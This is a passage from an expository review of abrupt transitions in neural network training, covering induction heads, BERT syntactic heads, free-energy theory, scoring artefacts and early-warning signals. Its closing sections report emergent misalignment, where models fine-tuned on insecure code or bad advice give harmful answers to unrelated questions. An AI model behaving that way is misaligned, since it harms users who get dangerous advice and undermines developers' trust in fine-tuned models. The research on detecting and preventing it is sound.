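Two solvable models imply that a longer context delays the onset of specialization, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that it reduces the number of updates needed. In the attention model of Sagitova and colleagues, the time needed to leave the symmetric state grows in proportion to the sequence length when sequences are long. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a model closer to the real mechanism, in which a network sees N pairs of items and labels and must recall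 the label of one item. Three parameters must grow, always in the same order, before the induction head works, and the total time grows as N².

One suggested reason is that a longer context adds only distractors in an artificial recall task, but in natural text it also adds repetitions, which strengthen the signal. In the attention model, the escape time is inversely proportional to the signal strength, so the signal would have to grow as L^1.62 for the escape time to shrink as L^−0.62 instead of growing as L.

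One of their own experiments is evidence against this explanation. They kept the batch size and context length fixed and changed only the share of chunks that contain a repeated pair. With fewer repetitions, the induction heads were weaker but began forming at the same time. If the heads formed by escape from a saddle, a weaker signal should have delayed them.

The exponent for batch size is easier to explain. With accurate gradients, the number of updates would not depend on the batch size B. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. If the gradients are mostly sampling noise, their size shrinks as 1/√B, so the useful part of each step grows as √B and the number of updates falls as B^−0.5. The measured exponent of −0.37 lies between these limits of 0 and −0.5. This rough argument doesn't support a bifurcation in particular,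 because it would apply to anything a network learns slowly with Adam.

The regression could easily have missed an effect of model size, because the escape time in the attention model depends on the token dimension only through its logarithm. The model also predicts that doubling the number of heads doubles the escape time, but the networks with 350 million parameters, which had 16 heads per layer, showed no such delay relative to those with 50 million, which had eight. This discrepancy may not matter much, since the prediction comes from averaging the outputs of the heads, which real transformers don't do.

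Other experiments fit the general idea of a slow escape better. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads. Although the heads appeared abruptly, the influential samples were spread evenly throughout training. Influential samples from earlier or later stages worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the window of emergence, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the samples in that window. One would expect this if a small displacement grows exponentially from the first step, because the steps before the visible change would matter as much as those during it. The paper concludes that heads appear once the model has seen a critical number of tokens. That number cannot be universal, because in the equation it varies greatly with batch size and context length.

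The escape may also involve more than one unstable direction. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024) held chosen activations fixed throughout training on artificial data and found three subcircuits whose interaction produces the abrupt change. If parts of a circuit are useful only in combination, the loss near the starting point depends on their product. With three such parts, the starting point would be a saddle without curvature, and the time before the abrupt change would depend much more strongly on the initial weights than it does at a saddle with curvature.

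### What ten checkpoints can resolve

Most researchers cannot retrain a large model to see when its heads form, so they rely on checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten checkpoints each from Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and eight from OLMoE, for which the full ten were not available. OLMoE has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion of them for each token.

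Xu tested every head on 2,000 random sequences that contained a repeated token. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the correct earlier position at least 50 times as strongly as to an average position.

| Model | First sampled checkpoint with three or more induction heads | Sampled checkpoint before it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6.3 billion tokens | 1.1 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 10 billion |
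| OLMoE | 20 billion | none published |

These figures are upper limits on when the third head formed, and for OLMoE there is no lower limit. Xu's calibration measurements narrow the range for Pythia. At 2.1 billion tokens, the strongest head already scored 125. The head that was the strongest induction head in the finished model scored 0.2 at 0.5 billion tokens and 3.9 at 1.1 billion. A rise that starts between these two points is consistent with the 820 million tokens given by Aoyama and colleagues' equation, although Pythia 1B was one of the models they used to fit the equation.

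The other two models, OLMo and OLMoE, cannot be used to test the equation because their first published checkpoints come after the predicted onset. OLMo processed about as many tokens per update as Pythia, so its predicted onset is below one billion tokens for a context length of 2,048 or 4,096, but its first checkpoint is at two billion. OLMoE's predicted onset is a little over one billion tokens, and its first checkpoint is at 20 billion.

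The spacing between checkpoints also makes it hard to tell how abrupt a transition is. Xu tracked attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains. In OLMo, their share of all heads rose from 7 percent at 117 billion tokens to 70 percent at 264 billion, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. But 70,000 updates separate those checkpoints, and a smooth rise over that interval would produce the same two numbers. The order of events is more certain, because in OLMo and OLMoE sinks made up half of all heads only after 11 to 21 times as many tokens as the first three induction heads took to form, a gap much wider than the checkpoint spacing.

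Xu also looked for an early sign that a head will specialize, using the participation ratio, which measures how many directions a head's output effectively varies in. For Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, before the head had any preference for the correct position. In all ten of the final induction heads that Xu examined, the ratio was high at or before the checkpoint where the head passed the test. However, heads with other functions also have high ratios, so a high ratio indicates that a head is starting to specialize but doesn't identify its function.

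Induction heads do not necessarily keep that role throughout training. Of the heads that were either among the first to pass the test or passing it at the end of training, only about a third were both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from scores of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Disabling Pythia's three fading heads when they first formed lowered accuracy on the copying test by 10 percentage points, but disabling them at the end made no difference. One of OLMoE's faded heads still mattered, because it had switched to finding the earlier occurrence of the current token, another step in the same mechanism. In the solvable attention models, by contrast, heads keep their roles once they have specialized. A theory of the first transition could therefore predict that the model will learn to copy, but not which heads will do the copying later.

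### Syntactic heads in BERT

BERT is an older language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by checking how often the word a head attends to most is the grammatical parent of the current word. They trained the 12-layer BERT-Base from three random starts.

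In every run, the score rose abruptly during a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The model's grammar, measured by how often it assigned the higher probability to the correct sentence in a nearly identical pair, improved only after the heads had formed. The researchers located each onset at the sharpest bend in the measured curve, so their method can identify an onset only after the curve has been measured.

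The researchers tested whether the model needs these heads by adding a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. With the penalty in place throughout training, the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities, but at around step 6,000 it developed another strategy that lowered its loss. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model than no penalty, although the advantage disappeared with longer training. The two strategies therefore compete, and the one that the model normally develops is not the best one to start with. Calculating the growth rates near the symmetric state might predict which strategy appears first, but not which one eventually leads to the better model.

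Catteau and colleagues separated the effect of data from that of training time by training a smaller BERT, with four layers of eight heads each, on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. They used five random starts for each size, trained every model for 10,000 steps and evaluated the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text. The syntactic score was low for small datasets and rose sharply over a limited range of sizes.

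Catteau and colleagues trained models on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences for 15,000 steps, and the heads appeared only when the dataset was large enough, no matter how long training continued. This largely answers the objection that models with little data lack the heads only because they overfit early, so that their best checkpoint may come before the heads have had time to form. The exact threshold may still depend on the procedure, because choosing the best checkpoint acts as a form of regularization whose strength varies with the learning rate.

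Together, the two BERT studies suggest that data was not the limiting factor in the single runs. The largest dataset used by Catteau and colleagues, 7.7 million tokens, was enough for syntactic heads to form. The model of Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had processed about 2.6 billion tokens by step 20,000. If its data threshold was at all similar, it passed that threshold very early, and the rest of the delay was escape time. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in size and sequence length.

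The solvable model that Catteau and colleagues studied predicts that stronger features need less data than weaker ones. In BERT, however, the four most frequent grammatical relations in the test set, including those between nouns and their articles and between verbs and their subjects, all emerged at about the same dataset size. Either the relations have similar strengths or BERT acquires them together through some shared structure. The solvable model correctly led the researchers to expect a threshold in dataset size, but it did not predict the threshold's value or the order in which the relations would emerge.

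### Free energy as a rival predictor

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, predicts transitions without asking whether any state becomes unstable. It compares whole regions of the space of weights. Given n training examples, the probability that the Bayesian posterior assigns to a region depends on the region's free energy, which for large n is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n + c

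L is the lowest loss in the region, and c is roughly constant. The *learning coefficient* λ measures complexity. It is defined using the set of weights near the region's best point whose loss is at most ε above L. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the set's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, and λ is 1/4. When λ is low, the weights can change in many ways with hardly any effect on the loss, so they don't need to be set as precisely.

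The region with the lowest free energy dominates the posterior. With few examples, a simple region can dominate despite its higher loss. As n grows, the loss term grows faster than the logarithmic term, and at some critical n the posterior moves to a region with lower loss and higher λ.

Chen, Lau and colleagues could calculate such a transition in the toy model of superposition, a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs the inputs from them. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. The network represents inputs as directions in a plane, and in its main configurations these directions point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7, while the hexagon has a lower loss, 0.0482, and a higher λ, 8.5. With the constants included, the formula gives a transition from pentagon to hexagon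 at n = 601. In weights sampled from the posterior, the hexagon became more common than the pentagon at about n = 600.

This prediction is quantitative, but it required the loss, the learning coefficient and the constant for both polygons. Without the constants, the formula gives about 445. Chen, Lau and colleagues point out that predictions are more reliable when the critical n is large, because small errors in λ and c then matter less.

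The prediction also concerns the posterior, not a training run. The pentagon need not become unstable at n = 601, so gradient descent could stay there, as in the first-order transitions of the committee machines. The network did jump between polygons during training, and every observed jump lowered the loss and raised λ. This agrees with the direction the theory predicts, but the theory does not give the number of steps.

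### Stages in a small transformer

Nobody can list the competing regions for a language model, so researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which is λ around the current weights. They make small random changes to the weights while favouring low loss, and measure the average rise in loss, which is smaller when λ is lower.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, made this estimate throughout the training of a two-layer language model with three million parameters. They divided the run into stages at the points where the curve of the estimate was momentarily flat, then looked for what the model had learned in each stage.

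| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads and in-context learning |
| after 17,000 | no large change found |

The heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to work together during the second stage, before this was visible in the outputs or attention patterns. This is further evidence that a long preparation precedes the abrupt change.

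The stage boundaries match recognizable changes well, and the method finds them without those changes being specified in advance. But Hoogland and colleagues located the boundaries after training, by smoothing the finished curve, and they do not claim that changes in λ cause the stages. The estimate is also strictly valid only at a minimum of the loss, and a network during training is usually not at one.

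The stage in which the previous-token heads formed does not fit the simplest version of the theory, because the estimated λ fell, whereas the standard transition raises it. The free-energy formula allows λ to fall if the loss stays about the same, because a simpler configuration then has lower free energy. Hoogland and colleagues leave open the full explanation of such stages. A theory in which a network only adds one feature after another would not explain them either.

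They also tried Hessian statistics on a second small transformer, trained on regression problems, and these did not reveal the stage boundaries. Simple ways of monitoring curvature may therefore miss such boundaries. This result does not rule out a bifurcation, because common summaries such as the trace and the largest eigenvalue describe the steep directions, whereas a loss of stability shows up in the smallest eigenvalue.

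Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated λ for each head separately in the same kind of model. The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged, and grouping the curves by shape sorted the heads by function. The divergence looks like a broken symmetry, but the curves don't show whether the common state had become unstable. The two induction heads had nearly the same λ on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher λ on code. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that the head with the higher value specialized in patterns typical of code. They then disabled each head in turn, and the examples on which performance fell most confirmed the prediction. This correctly predicted what a trained head does, but didn't address when it would form.

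### Dates given in advance

Only the equation of Aoyama and colleagues uses the settings of an ordinary language-model run to predict, before training starts, when the heads will form. They tested it on held-out models from their own collection but did not publish a prediction for a run that had yet to take place. Such a test would take little compute because the heads form so early. It would be most informative with a batch size and context length far from those in the fit, and with a different learning rate.

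The free-energy formula gave a correct critical number in the toy model. Using it the same way on a language model requires the loss and learning coefficient of the configuration that contains the new heads, and that configuration does not exist until the heads have formed. An earlier run of a similar model could supply both values, but it would also show when the heads form.

A stability calculation has an advantage here in principle, because it needs only the state before the transition. But none of these studies computed the curvature of the loss at a language model's unspecialized state and used it to predict when heads would separate.

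Experiments could still distinguish these accounts. If heads form when training escapes a saddle with a fixed downward curvature, halving the learning rate of plain gradient descent should double the number of updates before they appear. Making the initial displacement from the saddle ten times smaller should add only a constant delay. The critical n of the free-energy formula depends on neither the learning rate nor the starting point. An experimenter could vary both in a two-layer model, where a full run takes only a billion tokens.

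## Telling a real transition from an artefact and seeing it coming

For most abilities of a language model, nobody can write down the unspecialized state, let alone compute its Hessian. Researchers can still test for a transition by training many networks or by measuring the fluctuations of one network. But first they have to rule out that the scoring method produced the jump.

### Jumps made by the scoring

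Suppose a test asks for a ten-token answer and accepts it only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | All of 10 tokens right | All of 40 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Accuracy per token can rise slowly from 0.80 to 0.95 while the score on a task that requires ten correct tokens in a row rises from 0.11 to 0.60. If the task requires forty, the score stays near zero until accuracy per token passes about 0.90. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this kind of all-or-nothing scoring explains the sudden abilities others had reported in larger models, and that continuous measures make the curves smooth.

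The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't cover every case. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, 8 percent of the most sudden tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, stayed sudden. The objection is also weaker against measurements with no pass mark. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* measured, in nats (the natural unit of loss), how much better Pythia models predict random text when it repeats. The advantage was about 0.02 nats after 1.07 billion tokens of training and 9.7 nats at the next public checkpoint, near 2.1 billion. No scoring threshold can explain that rise, though a network escaping from a saddle would produce such a rise without any bifurcation.

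Continuous measures can have the opposite problem and hide an abrupt change. If a new ability lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in a thousand, the average loss falls by only 0.005 nats, and the curve still looks smooth. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* treats the objection as a reason to choose a proper order parameter and to check how the change depends on system size. By 2026 the dispute had moved in this direction. Few would deny that scoring can create a jump, and the open question is what causes the jumps that scoring doesn't explain.

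### Runs that fall into two groups

A sudden jump in ability as models get larger may be due to chance. Most curves of ability against model size use one training run per size, so they cannot show how much the outcome depends on the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. With the same data and settings, some seeds gave a smooth curve across sizes and others gave a sudden jump.

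Suppose successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs score 5 percent, and the probability of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as the model grows. The average score then rises from 39 to 56 percent, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 percent. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see the jump. In the addition experiments, the most common score also jumped, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

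Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The runs still formed two groups, so the grouping is not a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

They then tried language models. Repeating a full pretraining run 80 times would cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models, randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With 5 percent MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 copies of the smaller model scored near zero. With 10 percent, one group stayed near zero and another reached at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, every copy was near the guessing level or above it. The losses at 10 percent also fell into two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a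 single group (p < 0.001). Much of this split reflects whether a copy learned the answer format, because a copy that scores zero has not learned to reply with one of the offered letters. The copies also shared most of their pretrained weights, so the experiment probably understates how much fully independent runs would differ.

### What symmetry breaking predicts about the groups

Near a threshold, small random differences decide which branch a system takes, so the theory predicts some variation between runs. But an ordinary pitchfork bifurcation does not predict separate groups of successful and failed runs, because its two branches differ only in which unit learned which feature, and networks on either branch perform equally well. A researcher would therefore see two groups of runs in the signed order parameter but only one in the test scores.

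A first-order transition does predict them, because the old and new states are both stable over some range of the control parameter, as in the sigmoidal committee machines. The new state is also well separated from the old one as soon as it exists. Zhao and colleagues found this separation in the addition task. No run succeeded in the smallest models, and once the models had three layers or two heads per layer, a successful group appeared, already fully separated from the unsuccessful runs. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes. This resembles a first-order transition, but layers and heads come in whole numbers, and the step from one head to two is too coarse to rule out a continuous change.

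Their grammar experiment is consistent with this. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules equally well, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. Most six-layer models applied the structure rule perfectly to new sentences, and some consistently applied the word-order rule. The three-layer models clustered around 70 percent and followed neither rule reliably. Both rules look like stable states that only the larger models can reach.

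Runs can also split into two groups without there being two stable states. If every run is escaping from the same saddle and the researcher stops them all at the same step, some will have escaped and others will not have. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition models until they fitted the training data, which makes this explanation less likely, but in grokking, models generalize long after they fit the training data. Training the failed runs for much longer would distinguish the two explanations, because runs that had only been stopped too early would escape over time, while runs in a second stable state would stay there.

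### Four tests

Physicists have several ways to tell a genuine transition from a curve that is merely steep, but each can give a false positive in a neural network.

| Test | Second-order transition | First-order transition | Possible imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the system | The change sharpens at a predictable rate | The jump sharpens | Longer answers under all-or-nothing scoring |
| Repeat the run | Variance between runs peaks at the threshold | Runs form two groups | Runs stopped partway through an escape |
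| Reverse the control parameter | The system returns along the same path | It returns at a different value (hysteresis) | A parameter that changes too fast for the system to follow |
| Disturb the system slightly | Recovery slows without limit at the threshold | Recovery may stay fast until the jump | Flat directions of the loss unrelated to the transition |

The first test is the most demanding, and Boltzmann machines trained on real data have passed it. It works only if the researcher enlarges the network without changing the scoring, because scoring longer answers also sharpens an artefact. When all ten tokens of an answer must be correct, the pass rate climbs from 10 to 90 percent as accuracy per token rises from 0.79 to 0.99. With a hundred tokens, the same climb takes place between 0.977 and 0.999.

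A peak in variance is weaker evidence of a real transition. If a share q of runs succeeds, the variance of their scores is q(1 − q) times the squared gap between the two groups, so it peaks when half the runs succeed, regardless of what caused the split. The full distribution of scores is more informative, because a steep scoring curve can spread one group of runs widely but does not by itself create a second group.

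To test for hysteresis, a researcher would have to start with a network that has already specialized, instead of the usual random weights, then strengthen the weight penalty or remove data and continue training. If the network stays specialized at settings where new networks fail to specialize, both states are stable there. Repeating the experiment while changing the settings more slowly checks that the network had time to respond.

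### Why recovery slows

Recovery from a disturbance is the only one of these tests that could give a warning during a single run. In the pitchfork equation with μ below zero, a small push away from x = 0 leaves the cubic term negligible. What remains is

dx/dt ≈ μx, so x(t) = x(0) exp(−|μ|t)

The disturbance shrinks by a factor of e in a time 1/|μ|, which is 1 unit at μ = −1, 10 units at −0.1 and 100 at −0.01. This slowing as μ approaches zero is called *critical slowing down*. For gradient descent near a minimum, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian corresponds to |μ|, so we can infer that eigenvalue from the recovery time without computing it directly.

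If training already supplies noise, the system doesn't need a deliberate push. Adding a random term σ dW to each small change in x gives x a variance of σ²/(2|μ|) and a correlation of exp(−|μ|s) between values a time s apart. As μ goes from −1 to −0.01, the variance grows a hundredfold and the correlation over one unit of time rises from 0.37 to 0.99.

In principle, the variance can also be used to estimate where the threshold lies. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, uses the fact that the variance grows as 1/distance to the threshold before a pitchfork bifurcation of either kind, but as 1/√distance before a saddle-node. Suppose the variance is 1 when the control parameter is 1, and 2 when the parameter is 2. A pitchfork would then lie at 3 and a saddle-node at about 2.33. The forecast therefore depends on the type of bifurcation, which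 the observer usually doesn't know.

Masuda's method fits the exponent along with the location and raises an alarm only if the resulting curve fits much better than a straight line. This comparison matters because steadily increasing noise also makes the variance rise, even when no bifurcation is near. In 100 simulations of a system with two stable states, the method always raised an alarm before the bifurcation at about 3.08. Its estimates of the location were less reliable, and those made at the earliest alarms were much too low.

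These simulations held the parameter fixed while the system settled, then took 100 samples for each estimate of the variance. Training rarely allows that. At μ = −0.1, samples have to be about 20 time units apart to be nearly independent, so collecting 100 takes 2,000 units. If μ rises by 0.01 per unit, it reaches zero in 10 units. Clarke (2026) found the same limit in a spatial model with strong coupling, where warnings based on changes over time were reliable only if outside conditions changed slowly relative to the system. With weak coupling, differences between places at a single moment gave a reliable warning even under rapid change. The spread across parallel training runs at a single step might give a similar warning, since measuring it doesn't require a long window.

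### Losses that move together

In 2026, Hennick and Corlouer proposed a version of this signal for networks in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. Their method records the loss on each example in a fixed probe set over a sliding window of training steps. The covariances between these losses form the "two-datapoint reduced density matrix", a term adapted from quantum chemistry. An entry is large when the losses on two examples rise and fall together. The idea is that a new ability affects many examples at once, so their losses should begin to move together while the network is still reorganizing.

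Two numbers summarize the matrix. The *spectral heat capacity* is the variance of its eigenvalues, and the *participation ratio*, (Σλ)²/Σλ², estimates how many independent patterns the fluctuations contain. For instance, four examples whose losses each have a variance of 1 always have a total variance of 4. If the losses fluctuate independently, all four eigenvalues are 1, so the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If they are perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so the heat capacity is 3 and the participation ratio is 1. The leading eigenvector also shows which examples are moving together, which is a clue to what the network is learning.

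Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions through critical slowing down. The reason is clear when the weights fluctuate by x along one softening direction. If the loss on example i changes by gᵢx, the covariance of the losses on examples i and j is gᵢgⱼ times the variance of x. That variance grows as the curvature falls, and a single eigenvalue of the covariance matrix grows with it.

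Interchangeable units are a harder case. Each example's loss, like the total, contains only even powers of the separation d between two such units, so it depends on d² rather than d. If d fluctuates by about 0.01, the losses change by only about 0.0001, which other fluctuations could easily hide. The covariance of the losses therefore starts very small, but it grows faster near the threshold because the variance of d² is proportional to the square of the variance of d. A hundredfold drop in curvature raises it ten-thousandfold.

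The heat capacity also depends on the overall amount of noise. Doubling every covariance quadruples the heat capacity but leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so a change in learning rate or batch size could look like a transition to someone who tracks only the heat capacity. The choice of probe set matters even more, because the matrix contains no sign of a new ability if none of the probe examples requires it.

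Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on deep linear networks, the formation of induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment. In all of these settings, researchers already knew that a transition would occur. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* objects that the work reports no lead time (how many steps of warning the method gives), no false-alarm rate and no comparison with simpler signals.

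### Jumps without warning

Critical slowing down occurs when the current state loses its stability, but a system can jump to another state while its current one is still stable. In the subcritical pitchfork with the stabilizing −x⁵ term, the distant state becomes lower in potential than x = 0 at μ = −3/16. The curvature at x = 0 is still 3/16 there, and a disturbance dies away in about five time units. If noise carries the system over the barrier at this point, recovery will have slowed little beforehand. With little noise, the system stays at x = 0 until μ approaches zero, and recovery slows as it would before a continuous transition. Whether a first-order transition gives warning therefore depends partly on how noisy the training is.

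*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that grokking is a noise-driven jump of this kind. In its account, the network stays in a stable but inferior state until random fluctuations carry it out, and the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If the wait is 1,000 times the shortest possible one, doubling the batch size makes it a million times the shortest. The evidence comes from a simple solvable model, and the paper predicts the same dependence for the usual grokking tasks. The chance of escaping in the next step is the same after 10,000 steps of waiting as after 100, so fluctuations during the wait can show how high the barrier is but not when the network will cross it.

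On a plateau at a saddle, the network's state is unstable from the start, so the network is not approaching a critical point. A disturbance along the unstable direction grows instead of dying away slowly. The variance between runs still rises before the loss visibly drops, doubling every 0.87 time units if the growth rate is 0.4. An alarm based on variance could therefore work in a deep linear network, which leaves one saddle after another. But the rise would not be caused by critical slowing down, and extrapolating the variance to a threshold would give a meaningless number. One way to tell the two situations apart is to copy the network, disturb one copy and train both on the same examples. The copies separate near a saddle but slowly converge near a critical point.

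### False alarms

An alarm that sounds before every transition is useless if it also sounds in runs without one. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) reported how often their alarm sounded before a transition and how often it sounded in runs without one, using transformers learning modular addition. At each step they recorded how much probability the network gave to the correct answer on 100 training examples. They then fitted a linear model to the changes in this distribution over short windows. The alarm sounded when the fit was ten times worse than the run's baseline in two successive windows.

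The alarm sounded in time for four of the five test runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also sounded in six of the twelve that did not. A more sensitive setting detected all five but gave false alarms in eleven of the twelve. On another set of random seeds, the original setting detected none of the transitions. Even with the detection and false alarm rates from the first set, the alarm would be hard to use where transitions are rare. If one run in twenty were going to grok, only about 8 percent of the alarms would be correct.

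*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* got better results with a less general method. It trained 30 small transformers with identical settings on an artificial language, and they learned to copy when induction heads formed, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. It used the formation of a previous-token head, the first half of the induction mechanism, as the alarm. This alarm came a median of 975 steps early and ranked the runs almost perfectly by when they would change. The best possible threshold on the training loss ranked them just as well but came only 50 steps early, when the change was already under way.

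The lead time between the alarm and the change depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Over 80 runs with various settings, the alarm came at a median of 84 percent of the time to the change, and a forecast based on this proportion held in all five runs at a new learning rate. The paper does not explain the proportion. Exponential escape from a saddle would produce a fixed proportion if only the growth rate changed, since both times would stretch by the same factor, but so would any process that simply ran more slowly.

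The paper also measured false alarms in networks that could not learn to copy, either because the text never repeated or because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. In a second language, where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten networks that could not learn to copy. Changing the alarm to also require some early improvement in copying removed these false alarms and still left a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across both languages, the alarm appropriate to each language did not go off in any of the 33 networks that could not learn to copy, which is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 percent.

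This success depended on knowing which ability was coming and which component precedes it. The label-free spectral signal at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before grokking, but it failed the paper's confirmation test, where it gave false alarms. It had been responding largely to changes the experimenter had made to the training.

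## Unwanted behaviour that appears during fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a model rarely know in advance which harmful behaviour to watch for, and it may have no obvious connection to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that had an unmentioned security flaw. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

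How often this happens depends on the model. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that, on eight open-ended questions, the share of misaligned answers was about 20 percent for GPT-4o, about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and 4.7 percent for an open Qwen model. In most studies, a second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a coherent answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. This cutoff can make a steady decline in alignment scores look sudden. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, lowering their mean from 75 to 60 raises the misaligned share from 0.1 to 2 percent, but lowering it from 45 to 30 raises the share from 16 to 50 percent.

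### A turn in the weights

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, made the effect easier to study. They produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, using datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They also produced it with a very small change to the weights, using *LoRA*, an efficient fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains only a small added matrix. At the lowest rank, 1, this matrix is the product of two vectors, b and a, so researchers can follow the whole fine-tune by tracking how these vectors change.

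To find turns in that movement, one compares a vector at step t with its values five steps earlier and five steps later. If the path is straight, the two displacements from step t point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. If the path doubles back, the cosine is +1. Turner and colleagues found a narrow window of steps in which the direction turned sharply and linked it to a rapid change from aligned to misaligned behaviour. They called both changes phase transitions.

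A turn in the weights does not require a bifurcation. LoRA normally starts with b at zero and a at random. Suppose that, for a short time, the training data push the full weight matrix in a constant direction M. Gradient descent then gives

db/dt = Ma and da/dt = Mᵀb

The component of b along each singular mode of M grows as sinh(σt) times that mode's initial share of a, where σ is the mode's strength. If two modes have strengths 2 and 1, and a starts with a tenth as much of the stronger mode as of the weaker one, b at first points about 11 degrees away from the weaker mode's direction. This angle grows to 45 degrees by t = 2.3 and about 80 degrees by t = 4. The starting point b = 0 was not stationary, so no state lost its stability during this turn.

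Noise can also raise the cosine. In a random walk, the steps before and after any moment are independent, so in many dimensions the cosine is close to 0 instead of −1. The cosine can therefore rise just because the weights have almost stopped moving in a consistent direction. Researchers reduce this problem by ignoring very small displacements.

### Order parameters in plain English

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, looked for the transition by measuring how much the distribution of the model's answers changes between neighbouring stretches of training. A peak in this measure marks a rapid change of any kind, including one that nobody thought to test for.

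To find out what has changed, the researchers used order parameters written in plain English, such as whether an answer is aligned with human values or how wordy it is. A language model judges each answer on that aspect, and the researchers then calculate how much of the total change in the distribution of answers the judgments alone capture. For a suitable measure of distance, this share cannot exceed 100 percent, because sorting answers into categories can lose information but cannot add any.

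A made-up example shows how to read these shares. Suppose that before a transition, 60 percent of a model's answers are long and aligned, and 40 percent are short and aligned. Afterward, 20 percent are long and aligned, 60 percent are short and aligned, and 20 percent are short and misaligned. Half the sum of the absolute differences, a standard measure of distance between distributions, is 0.4. The distance is 0.2 for alignment alone, a share of 50 percent, and 0.4 for length alone, a share of 100 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the misaligned answers are also short. A large share therefore does not show that an aspect caused the transition, and a transition in the outputs may consist mostly of changes unrelated to safety.

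Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed later in training than the peak in the gradient norm indicated. The gradient norm measures how steeply the training loss changes with the weights, so it need not peak when answers to unrelated questions change. An order parameter of this kind can show when a transition happened and which behaviours it affected, but it does not provide an equation for predicting the next one.

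*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a similar delay between learning the task and becoming misaligned. It tested checkpoints throughout 40-step runs on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93 percent of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. In five of seven such cases, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance. The onset varied widely, with the last safe checkpoint at step 8 in two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 and at step 36 in a run of the base version, which has had no training as an assistant. Such a delay could come from a slow escape from an unstable state, or from a steady drift that counts as misalignment only once it passes the grader's cutoff.

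### The dispute over the transition

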